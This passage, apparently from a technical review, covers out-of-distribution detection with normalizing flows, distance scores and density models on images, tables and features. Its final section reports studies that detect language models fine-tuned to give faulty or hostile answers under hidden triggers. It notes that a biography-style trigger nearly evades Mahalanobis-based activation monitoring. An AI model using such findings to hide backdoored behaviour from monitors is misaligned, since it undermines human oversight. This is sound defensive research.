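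Typicality tests become more sensitive when inputs arrive in batches. For M inputs, the test compares their mean log-likelihood with the average for normal data, and the standard deviation of that mean shrinks by a factor of √M. If anomalies score half a standard deviation too high, a single input provides almost no evidence, but in a batch of 100 the shift is five times the standard deviation of the mean. The whole batch has to be of one kind, because a single image of a house number among 99 ordinary photographs shifts the mean by only a hundredth of that image's deviation.

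Testing inputs in batches also magnifies the effect of errors in the model. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a batch typicality test on density models that are not flows, setting the threshold from the models' own samples. On tabular data, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the test flagged 5% of normal inputs one at a time but 75% of normal batches of 1,000. A flow would have the same problem unless the threshold were set using batches of held-out data.

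### Penalizing disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed training several models from different random starting points and scoring an input by

average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

The method assumes that the models will disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. It requires several times as much training but no examples of anomalies. In the 2018 experiments, averaging five Glows barely changed the gap between photographs and house numbers, so any improvement must come from the variance. If the models agreed perfectly on photographs, their log-likelihoods for a house number would need a standard deviation of about 48 nats to cancel a gap of 2,290 nats.

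The score also depends on the units, because it subtracts squared nats from nats. In bits per dimension, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.04, or more than 2,200 nats. Osada and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 on house numbers and 0.34 on celebrity faces, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

### How simplicity pulls images toward the origin

Osada and colleagues offer one account of why likelihood and typicality both fail. They propose that a flow and an image x satisfy

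(ε²/L²) × (1 − P) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

Here C(x) is the compressed size per dimension and C₁ is a constant. P is the latent probability inside a small ball of radius ε around the image's latent vector, and L limits how strongly the flow stretches distances nearby. When an image becomes simpler, the right side shrinks, so the left side must shrink too. This requires either P or L to grow, and both changes raise the likelihood. A larger P means the latent vector is in a denser region nearer the origin, and a larger L allows a larger volume term.

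The researchers based the inequality on experiments as a hypothesis and derive a version of it only for Gaussian data. It also can't force latent vectors toward the origin in practice, because 1 − P is almost exactly 1 everywhere. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 holds less than e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of a standard Gaussian's probability, even when centered at the origin. Their measurement that simpler images have shorter latent vectors is better evidence.

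That measurement explains why typicality tests can miss house numbers. In the researchers' view, a flow would normally send unfamiliar images beyond the typical radius of 55.4, but an image's simplicity moves it closer to the center. For house numbers the two effects happen to cancel, leaving the latent vectors close to 55.4, like those of photographs. Images simpler than house numbers should fall inside the radius and more complex ones outside it, so a typicality test should catch both.

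Images of random noise fit this prediction. Osada and colleagues averaged the noise over square blocks to simplify it, then applied the radius test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Block width in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The test catches pure noise and plain colours but fails on images between these extremes, so an engineer who checked it only on the extremes would wrongly conclude that it works.

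*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports that complexity and likelihood are also linked in rectified flows, a newer type of continuous flow trained to move data along nearly straight paths.

### Combining latent density with complexity

Osada and colleagues treat complexity as a second measurement instead of subtracting it at a fixed rate. They compute the latent log-density and compressed size of every training image, fit a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs, and flag new images whose pair is improbable. The method needs only normal data. Compressed size separates photographs from house numbers, and latent density separates photographs from faces, which are about as complex.

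Earlier detectors by Ahmadian and Lindsten and by Morningstar and colleagues also combined several statistics, including the volume term. Osada and colleagues left that term out because its behaviour depends on the architecture and it is slow to compute in residual flows. In their experiments it also tended to rise and fall with the latent density, so it may add little information.

The combined score with Glow was at least 0.83 on all 24 pairs, including 0.91 for house numbers. Other flows did worse on some pairs. ResFlow trained on house numbers scored 0.57 against photographs of towers, and an earlier residual flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.11 against noise averaged over 4×4 blocks.

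Kim and Yoon's later test confirmed the results on house numbers but not those on faces. With ResFlow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 in the 2024 test and 0.405 in their 2026 test. The two groups trained their flows differently and used different compressors, and neither has shown which difference explains the gap. Because the scores vary so much between tests, they give little reason to trust the detector on a new kind of anomaly.

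### Adding more noise to less familiar images

Kim and Yoon's own method builds on their finding that faint noise added to house numbers lowers their likelihood below that of photographs. A deployed detector does not know which inputs are anomalies, so the method uses similarity to the training data to decide how much noise each image gets:

1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and store its feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier computes from the image. Clip unusually large values.
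2. For a new image, compute λ, the highest cosine similarity between its feature vector and any stored one. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to every pixel value.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image and flag low values.

Suppose α is 0.4, a photograph has a similarity of 0.9, and a house number has one of 0.8. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the photograph gets noise of 0.04 and the house number gets 0.08. Doubling the noise raises its entropy by 3,072 × log 2, or 2,129 nats, nearly as much as the original gap of 2,290 nats. Kim and Yoon prove a lower bound on the difference in average log-likelihood that grows as anomalies receive more noise, but the bound contains a KL divergence that they cannot control.

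The method needs no anomalies for training, but it needs a classifier already trained on a huge set of labelled photographs. The researchers chose α = 0.4 after seeing that results on the test pairs were stable between 0.3 and 0.5. The table gives the AUROCs for all ten pairs, and every column except the last uses ResFlow. "Noise only" and "similarity only" are control experiments.

| Training data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Scaled noise | Noise only | Similarity only | Scaled noise, Glow |
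|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.866 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
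| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

No older score in Kim and Yoon's comparison does this well on every pair. The ten pairs do not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the anomalies are about as complex as the normal images and show similar subjects. The method failed most clearly in a separate test on altered handwritten digits. Its AUROC was only 0.62 for rotated digits and 0.70 for sheared or shifted ones, though it detected added noise and fog almost perfectly.

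### How much of the detection comes from the flow

In the noise-only control, Kim and Yoon discard the image after computing its similarity. The flow receives only Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α = 0.1. On ResFlow, this control does at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs and scores 0.0004 lower on the other.

In this control, λ is the only information about the image that the flow's score can contain. The 3,072 noise values are enough to estimate the noise level to within about 1.3%, so a flow whose likelihood falls steadily as noise increases can recover λ almost exactly. The flow then only measures a number that the classifier has already supplied. Using λ directly, without the flow, matches or beats the full method on nine of the ten pairs and loses by 0.0003 on the tenth.

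Kim and Yoon present the control as evidence that entropy, rather than image content, determines how a flow ranks inputs. They do not claim that their method beats similarity alone. The results support their conclusion about entropy, but they are much weaker evidence for a flow-based detector, because the classifier accounts for nearly all of the detection performance.

Kim and Yoon also looked for cases where the flow adds something. They replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated normal images from anomalies only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For flows trained on SVHN, the full method then scored 0.82 against CIFAR-10, 0.82 against CIFAR-100 and 0.78 against CelebA. The flow must have supplied the improvement, since the random numbers were not computed from the images. But plain likelihood already scores at least 0.995 on these three pairs, so the added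 noise destroyed most of a nearly perfect signal. They did not report this test on pairs where likelihood fails.

On the altered digits, where the similarities were real, the full method was at most 0.01 better than similarity alone and up to 0.02 worse.

*InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021), an earlier detector, also depends on a decision made outside the flow. It multiplies every shift and log-scale in a coupling flow by a switch c(x) that is either 1 or 0. When c(x) is 0, the flow leaves the input unchanged and the volume term is zero. A separate statistical test sets the switch by comparing encoded features of the new inputs with those of normal data. The low likelihoods of anomalies therefore come from that test rather than from anything the flow has learned about them.

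### Looking at the path through a continuous flow

A continuous flow moves each input along a path to the Gaussian, so it offers other measurements besides density. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the path's shape reveals mispronounced speech sounds. The study used F5-TTS, a public speech generator trained on about 100,000 hours of speech, without further training. The test recordings came from 78 children aged 6 to 11, and experts had labeled the mispronunciations.

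A single sound takes up only a small part of a recording, so a score for the whole recording would mostly reflect the voice, the microphone and the other sounds. The researchers ran the flow on the whole recording but added up the volume changes only over the coordinates that belong to one sound. Because the result is not a properly normalized density for that sound, they also computed relative scores, which compare a measurement under two conditions, such as with different context.

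The path scores rely on the flow's training, which encourages straight paths for familiar data. One score divides the straight-line distance between the path's ends by the path's length. The other averages the cosine of the angle between the direction travelled so far and the direction to the end point. Both scores are 1 for a straight path.

| Score | AUROC, absolute | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|
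| Likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Latent density | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Typical latent radius | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Distance divided by path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Cosine along the path | 0.516 | 0.738 |

In absolute form, likelihood was the best of the five scores, and the path scores performed close to chance. The path scores did better than likelihood only in relative form. Cao and colleagues illustrate the likelihood paradox with the vowel in "cat", where a mispronounced example received a higher likelihood than a correct one. Over the whole dataset, likelihood separated mispronounced from correct examples only weakly, but it did not generally rank the mispronounced ones higher.

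The best path score slightly exceeded an older method based on speech recognition, at 0.723, but a recent one reached 0.915. Speech recognizers learn to tell sounds apart, while the generator learns to reproduce everything in a recording.

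## Tables and extracted features: where flow likelihood works

Uncorrected flow likelihood works well on most tables of measurements, such as patient or payment records. It also works on many sets of feature vectors that a trained network has computed from images or text. Its failures on photographs therefore don't apply to all kinds of data. It is less clear how much a flow adds on tables and feature vectors, because a much simpler distance score may detect the same anomalies.

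### Forty-seven tables

*Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compares a flow with 13 other detectors on all of ADBench, a public collection of 47 tables and 10 sets of feature vectors. The researchers trained each detector on half of the normal rows, then tested it on the other half together with the anomalies. They used one setting per method for all 47 tables and averaged ten runs. The table shows results for the flow and five of the other detectors.

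| Method | Mean AUROC, one setting | Mean AUROC, best setting for each table | Ranked ninth or lower, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.858 | 0.869 | 6% |
| DRL (a neural network from 2025) | 0.836 | 0.860 | 9% |
| ICL (a neural network from 2022) | 0.821 | 0.849 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor (compares how crowded neighbouring points are) | 0.817 | 0.845 | 26% |
| Isolation forest (counts the random splits needed to isolate a point) | 0.801 | 0.804 | 21% |
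| DeepSVDD (distance from a centre in a network's output) | 0.769 | 0.805 | 49% |

The flow had the best average and came first or second on 40% of the tables. Its lead over DRL shrinks from 0.021 to 0.010 when each method uses its best setting for every table, and DRL then has fewer poor results. But choosing settings this way requires labelled anomalies, which an engineer may not have. The flow gained only 0.012 from this tuning, compared with 0.023 for DRL and 0.028 for ICL.

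A few anomalies in the training data had a limited effect on detection. When Kim and colleagues added anomalies equal to 5% of the normal rows, the AUROC on three tables fell by 0.025 to 0.055. Tests with artificial anomalies overstated the flow's performance. On a table of satellite data, the flow scored at least 0.99 on four kinds of artificial anomaly but only 0.83 on the real ones.

The typicality test made detection worse. The mean AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.818, and the share of tables on which the method ranked ninth or lower rose from 6% to 30%. On most tables, the anomalies have low likelihoods, so also flagging high likelihoods mainly adds false alarms.

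### What counts as an inversion

Kim and colleagues conclude that none of the 57 datasets shows the inversion seen on photographs. Under their strict definition, a dataset shows the inversion only if more than a share β of the competing methods have a higher AUROC than the flow and the smallest of these differences exceeds a margin γ. They tried values of β from 8/13 upwards and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

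The definition is meant to separate a fault in the flow from a dataset that is hard for every method. But with a margin of 0.3, a flow at chance level counts only if every rival that beats it scores above 0.8. A single weak rival can also keep a real inversion from being counted. If a flow scored 0.05, twelve rivals scored 0.95 and the last scored 0.10, the narrowest win would be 0.05, so the dataset would not count.

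The individual results support the conclusion better than the definition does. The flow's AUROC was above 0.9 on 27 of the 47 tables and between 0.5 and 0.6 on four. It was below 0.5 only on a table about yeast, where it was 0.465. Six of the 13 other methods scored even lower there, so the flow is not the only method that ranks these anomalies as normal. The typicality test raised the AUROC on this table by about 8%, which suggests that some of the anomalies have unusually high likelihoods.

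An earlier test also found no inversion in either direction. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on one class of particle collision and treated the other as anomalous, using two physics tables. The AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.71 on the 15-column table and 0.73 and 0.88 on the 50-column table. All four are above chance, though the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped heavily.

### A flow whose score is a distance

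The flow in the main comparison was NICE, whose coupling layers only shift values. Because its volume term is constant, ranking inputs by likelihood is the same as ranking them by distance from the origin in latent space. If the flow were linear, that distance would be the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean of the normal data relative to the data's spread in each direction, but NICE learns a curved version of it.

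DeepSVDD also trains a network to bring normal rows close to a centre and scores new rows by their distance from it, yet its mean AUROC was 0.09 lower. This may be because an ordinary network, unlike an invertible map such as NICE, can ignore a measurement or send very different rows to the same point. NICE also cannot pull normal rows inward by shrinking space only around them.

An affine layer can learn that one measurement predicts another more precisely at some values than at others, but a single shift-only layer can't, because its volume term is constant. Suppose the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the first measurement is low and 1 when it is high. An error of 0.5 is then five standard deviations at low values and half a standard deviation at high values, but the shift-only layer penalizes both equally.

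The extra flexibility did not improve detection. When Kim and colleagues replaced NICE with RealNVP, whose volume term varies, the mean AUROC fell slightly, from 0.858 to 0.848. This was still higher than the mean for any of the 13 competing methods, so likelihood also works on tables when the volume term contributes to the score. RealNVP may have scored lower partly because it used NICE's settings, apart from the learning rate. MAF, the autoregressive flow, trained reliably on only seven of the tables and did worse than NICE on five of those.

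### Testing dimension as the cause

Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour photograph has 3,072 values. Kim and colleagues argue that this difference partly explains why likelihood works on tables. They extend the entropy argument of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem to data with independent coordinates. If every coordinate of the anomalies is concentrated enough to score higher than normal data on average, their total advantage grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. The spread of the scores usually grows more slowly, so the inversion becomes more severe as coordinates are added.

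To test this, they used independent component analysis to describe each image by a smaller set of numbers, then trained RealNVP on those numbers.

| Training data | Anomalies | 1,024 numbers | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

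Fewer dimensions weakened the inversion, as the theory predicts, but all three inverted pairs were still below 0.5 with only 30 numbers per image. Many tables with that many columns show no inversion. The flow also reached 0.875 on the widest table in the collection, which describes internet advertisements and has 1,555 columns.

The contrast that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2020 is even harder to explain by dimension. They passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the 1,792 features it computed for each image instead of on the pixels.

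| Training data | Anomalies | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |

Flows trained on SVHN features also scored close to 1 against both other datasets, but they had already worked on pixels.

For independent coordinates, the gap between average scores is proportional to the dimension D, and the spread of the scores is proportional to √D. Going from 3,072 pixel dimensions to 1,792 feature dimensions would therefore reduce the gap, measured in standard deviations, by only 24%. If the scores were Gaussian, that would raise the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to about 0.12. It rose to 0.73, so most of the improvement must come from what the features describe. A classifier's features depend less on the similarity of neighbouring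 pixels, which misleads a flow on pixels, and more on what objects an image shows.

Kim and colleagues' second explanation is the correlation between columns. They measure it by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of coordinates, so strongly correlated data have a low ratio. The ratio is 0.3% for CIFAR-10 pixels and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. But correlation cannot be the whole explanation either, because likelihood works well on their CIFAR-10 feature vectors, which are also strongly correlated. Those vectors have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 in 1,000 coordinates, a ratio of 2.3%, which is far closer to the ratio for the pixels than to those for the tables.

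High dimension can still make a flow's density less accurate. In a synthetic test, Kim and colleagues trained NICE on 10,000 points from one Gaussian and used a Gaussian with a different mean and equal entropy as the anomalies. The exact density would rank the anomalies lower on average in any dimension, but the flow's AUROC fell toward 0.5 as the dimension grew. The decline began at 50 dimensions when the two Gaussians were close together and somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 when they were further apart. It disappeared when they replaced the ReLU-like units in the flow's networks with smoother ones. Swapping the two Gaussians also removed it in most cases. They did not see the problem on real data.

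### What the features leave out

ADBench's feature sets are a harder test than telling faces from house numbers. Its CIFAR-10 set, for example, treats one class of photograph as normal and the other classes as anomalies. The table compares the flow with the best of six competing neural-network methods on each set.

| Feature set | Flow | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.946 | 0.938 |
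| MVTecAD (photographs of manufactured products) | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| MNIST-C (corrupted digits) | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| AG News | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.697 | 0.675 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.501 | 0.540 |

The flow was best on nine of the ten sets, but scores varied much more between sets than between detectors. All seven methods scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on SVHN and between 0.46 and 0.54 on IMDb. These scores are near chance, probably because the features barely separate the anomalies from the normal data. The comparison left out Mahalanobis distance and the six simpler methods from the test on tables, so it doesn't show that these features need a flow.

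Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* how features can lose the information needed to detect unusual inputs. They trained a classifier to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require the details that separate cats from dogs, and the classifier's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

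Larger networks trained on more varied images keep more of this information. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and known anomalies. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a detector with curved boundaries, such as a flow, might separate features that a linear classifier cannot.

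### When a worse fit detects more

Even when the features contain the right information, a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unusual inputs. Li and colleagues showed this with the ImageNet features of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They modelled the features as a mixture of Gaussians, with one cluster per class and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Estimating Σ from the data gave normal images a high likelihood. They then blended Σ with the identity matrix, which corresponds to equally spread out, uncorrelated features. As they increased the identity matrix's weight, the likelihood of normal images fell, but the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

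A likely reason is that an accurate density gives weight to features unrelated to the anomalies. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image. Suppose that in normal images these are independent with variance 1, and that anomalies differ only by a shift of three standard deviations in one of them. A detector using only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.97. The exact density uses the squared distance over all 2,048 features, which varies by about 64 from image to image, while the shift adds only 9 on average, so its AUROC is 0.54.

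Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection on real data. For each kind of anomaly, they kept only the 32 to 256 directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But the best directions differed between kinds of anomaly, so an engineer with only normal data cannot tell which ones to drop. With one network, for example, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of photographs of textures and photographs of plants and animals.

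Their general argument, which also underlies likelihood ratios, is that whether x is an anomaly depends on p(x | anomaly) / p(x), not on p(x) alone. They illustrate this with normal data from a Gaussian centred at 0 and anomalies from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable centre μ.

| Centre of the model | AUROC, anomalies at 2 | AUROC, anomalies at −2 |
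|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 (exact density) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| μ = −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| μ far below 0 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving the centre to the left worsens the model's fit but improves detection of anomalies on the right, which is the case Li and colleagues describe. The last column shows that the same shift reduces detection to chance or below when the anomalies are on the left. A worse fit therefore helps only when its errors happen to suit the anomalies. An engineer who does not know where the anomalies lie has no reason to prefer the worse model, and the exact density is the only one of the three that works on both sides.

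A density can also be too detailed for its purpose. In another of their examples, the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learns the breeds correctly therefore rates every dog as log 100, or 4.6 nats, more unusual than every cat. A model that separates the data only by species would be better for detecting other animals.

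### Flows and distance scores on pretrained features

In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) added a small flow to a trained image classifier. They report strong results for anomalies that differ greatly from the normal data. For example, after one pass through the training data, the flow's likelihood separated ImageNet from photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.982, 7.8 percentage points above the best earlier result.

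Distance scores have since improved as well. The usual one compares the feature vector z with the mean m_c of each class c and takes the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance:

d²(z) = min over c of (z − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_c)

The Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one covariance matrix, so there is no second network to train. But its performance varies greatly between classifiers. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced this to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much for the formula's Gaussian model. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 networks and outperformed other recent methods. *MahaVar* (2026) adds to this version a measure of how much an input's distances to the classes vary, since a normal input should be close to one class and far from the rest.

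Müller and Hein got better detection from features that fit the Gaussian model better. This does not necessarily contradict the experiment of Li and colleagues, who made the model worse but kept the same features. Müller and Hein changed the features themselves by removing their length. Likelihoods before and after such a change are not comparable, and detection may have improved partly because length was irrelevant to the anomalies.

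The same step would expose an ordinary flow to manifold overfitting, because vectors of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) avoids this by defining the density on the sphere itself. The method is trained on healthy examples and then used to find abnormal regions in images. DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, turns each patch of the image into a feature vector, and a second network predicts the direction of that vector from the preceding patches. Because the width of the density is fixed, the log-likelihood depends only on the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual directions, so the density model produces a distance score, as NICE does.

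*Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) fitted a full mixture density to features from the earlier DINOv2 but abandoned its likelihood as a score, partly because one cluster usually dominated the total. Some abnormal images were also matched to the wrong cluster when the researchers used the likelihood of the best cluster or the ordinary distance to its centre. They instead scored patches by cosine similarity to the nearest cluster centre.

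*SAFe* (2026), which marks anomalous regions within an image, keeps the full flow likelihood. It trains flows on features from three stages of a network and gives them the class y as an extra input. The anomaly score comes from the total density over the known classes,

p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) P(y)

where P(y) is the share of class y in the training data. Modelling each class separately reduces the excess density that a single flow tends to leave between classes. The same densities also identify the most likely class. Likelihoods from the three stages have different scales, so *SAFe* rescales each by its typical spread on held-back data before adding them.

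These studies used different features and anomalies, so their results do not show whether a flow detects more than a good distance score. Answering that requires running both on the same inputs. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, does this with an eight-layer RealNVP and Mahalanobis distances based on 1 to 128 clusters. The number of clusters is chosen using only normal data.

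## Flagging unusual inputs to a language model

An engineer can flag unusual inputs to a deployed language model by scoring the text or the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The model already assigns a probability to the text it reads, but its activations require a separate density model or distance score. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a flow and several distance scores on the same model's activations. The flow's density ranked last among the ten detectors they trained for that model using only trusted prompts.

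### Perplexity and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text, much as PixelCNN does with pixel values. Longer texts have lower probabilities, so researchers usually average over the N tokens u₁, …, u_N and report the perplexity:

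perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 12 means that the model predicted the text about as well as a uniform guess among 12 tokens. Perplexity has no volume term because tokens are discrete. It also takes little extra computation, since the model already computes token probabilities as it runs.

A language model's activations are continuous, so a flow can estimate their density. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Two simpler ways to flag unusual inputs are the Mahalanobis distance from the activations of normal prompts and the local outlier factor.

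### A flow on the activations of Llama 3.1

Johnston and colleagues wanted to detect when a model answers in an abnormal way, even if the prompt looks ordinary. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains the name Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text and comparing city populations.

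With only two names, a detector could succeed just by recognizing "Alice", so the researchers used 16 names of each kind. This made detection on Mistral harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. The detectors trained only on trusted prompts, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, and a good detector should score the Bob-like prompts as more anomalous.

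They trained the flow on Llama's activations before fine-tuning. Its target was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They then computed two scores from the same flow: the density it assigns to the activations and the Mahalanobis distance between its output and its outputs for trusted prompts. The table gives AUROCs for Llama after combining the scores from different layers.

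| Task | Flow density | Distance on flow outputs | Distance on activations | Local outlier factor on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.489 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.426 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.882 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.497 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Population | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
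| Sentiment | 0.565 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| Language inference | 0.522 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Science questions | 0.457 | 0.340 | 0.365 | 0.572 |
| Mean | 0.581 | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

On addition, density averaged 0.475 over single layers, while distance on the flow's outputs averaged 0.994. Density was also erratic. At layer 23 it scored 0.364 on addition and 0.906 on subtraction, though the tasks are very similar.

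The advantage of distance over density comes entirely from the five arithmetic tasks, where distance on the flow's outputs averages 0.99 and density averages 0.66. On the other five tasks, both are close to chance, with distance at 0.48 and density at 0.50.

Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on language inference, hemisphere and science questions, so those tasks contain no abnormal behaviour to detect. The paper says it excludes such cases, but its published means match averages over all ten tasks. Without these three tasks, density averages 0.62, the two distances 0.86 each and the local outlier factor 0.84. The gap between density and distance widens, and the local outlier factor no longer has the highest average.

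### What the comparison isolates

The flow's density and distance scores are both computed from the same outputs, so those outputs contained the information needed to detect Bob-like prompts in arithmetic, but the density did not reflect it. The distance was about as good on the raw activations, so the flow did not improve it.

The two scores also differ in what counts as normal. The density measures how common the activations are for the original model, regardless of the trusted prompts, while the distance is calculated from the trusted prompts' mean and covariance. Suppose one output of the flow follows a Laplace distribution centred at 0 with scale 1, trusted prompts fall around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and anomalous prompts fall at 0. The anomalies are five standard deviations from the trusted mean, so they are easy to detect by distance. But the Laplace log-density is −|z|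 − log 2, which is 0.5 nats higher at 0 than at 0.5, so by density the anomalies score as more normal than the trusted prompts.

The Mahalanobis distance is a density score, because it ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian fitted to the trusted prompts would. The experiment therefore compares a simple density fitted to the trusted prompts with a flexible density fitted to broader data. It does not show that a flow fitted to the trusted prompts would perform worse than the Mahalanobis distance. Training such a flow might be hard, because the trusted sets were small compared with the number of activations.

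Fine-tuning may also have moved the activations away from those the flow had learned. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a density model can still work despite such a shift. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. To test it, they added noise to activations, removed the noise with the diffusion model, and put the results back into Llama. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.051 in the base version and 0.086 in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the diffusion model still worked after fine-tuning, though less well.

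Their experiments with a smaller Llama also suggest that density models of activations can be improved, since the diffusion model's loss kept falling as they used more computing power. They did not test whether a better fit detects more anomalies, and the image experiments give reason to doubt that it does.

Johnston and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the language model. On the population task, the local outlier factor scored 0.987 with Mistral and 0.581 with Llama, although both models had learned the behaviour. The team tested the flow on Llama only, in one version, and on artificial tasks where a name triggers the abnormal answers.

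How well detection works also depends on the kind of trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained language models to give a hostile reply when a hidden trigger was present. Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached an AUROC of 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, but only 0.554 when it was a user biography describing a software engineer.

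Their own method scored 0.982 on the second condition. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. Losses on inputs that the model processes in the same way should change together, so the method treats an input as anomalous if its loss changes correlate only weakly with those of trusted inputs. This takes far more computation than calculating a distance, which needs only one pass through the model.

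### Perplexity as an alarm for odd text

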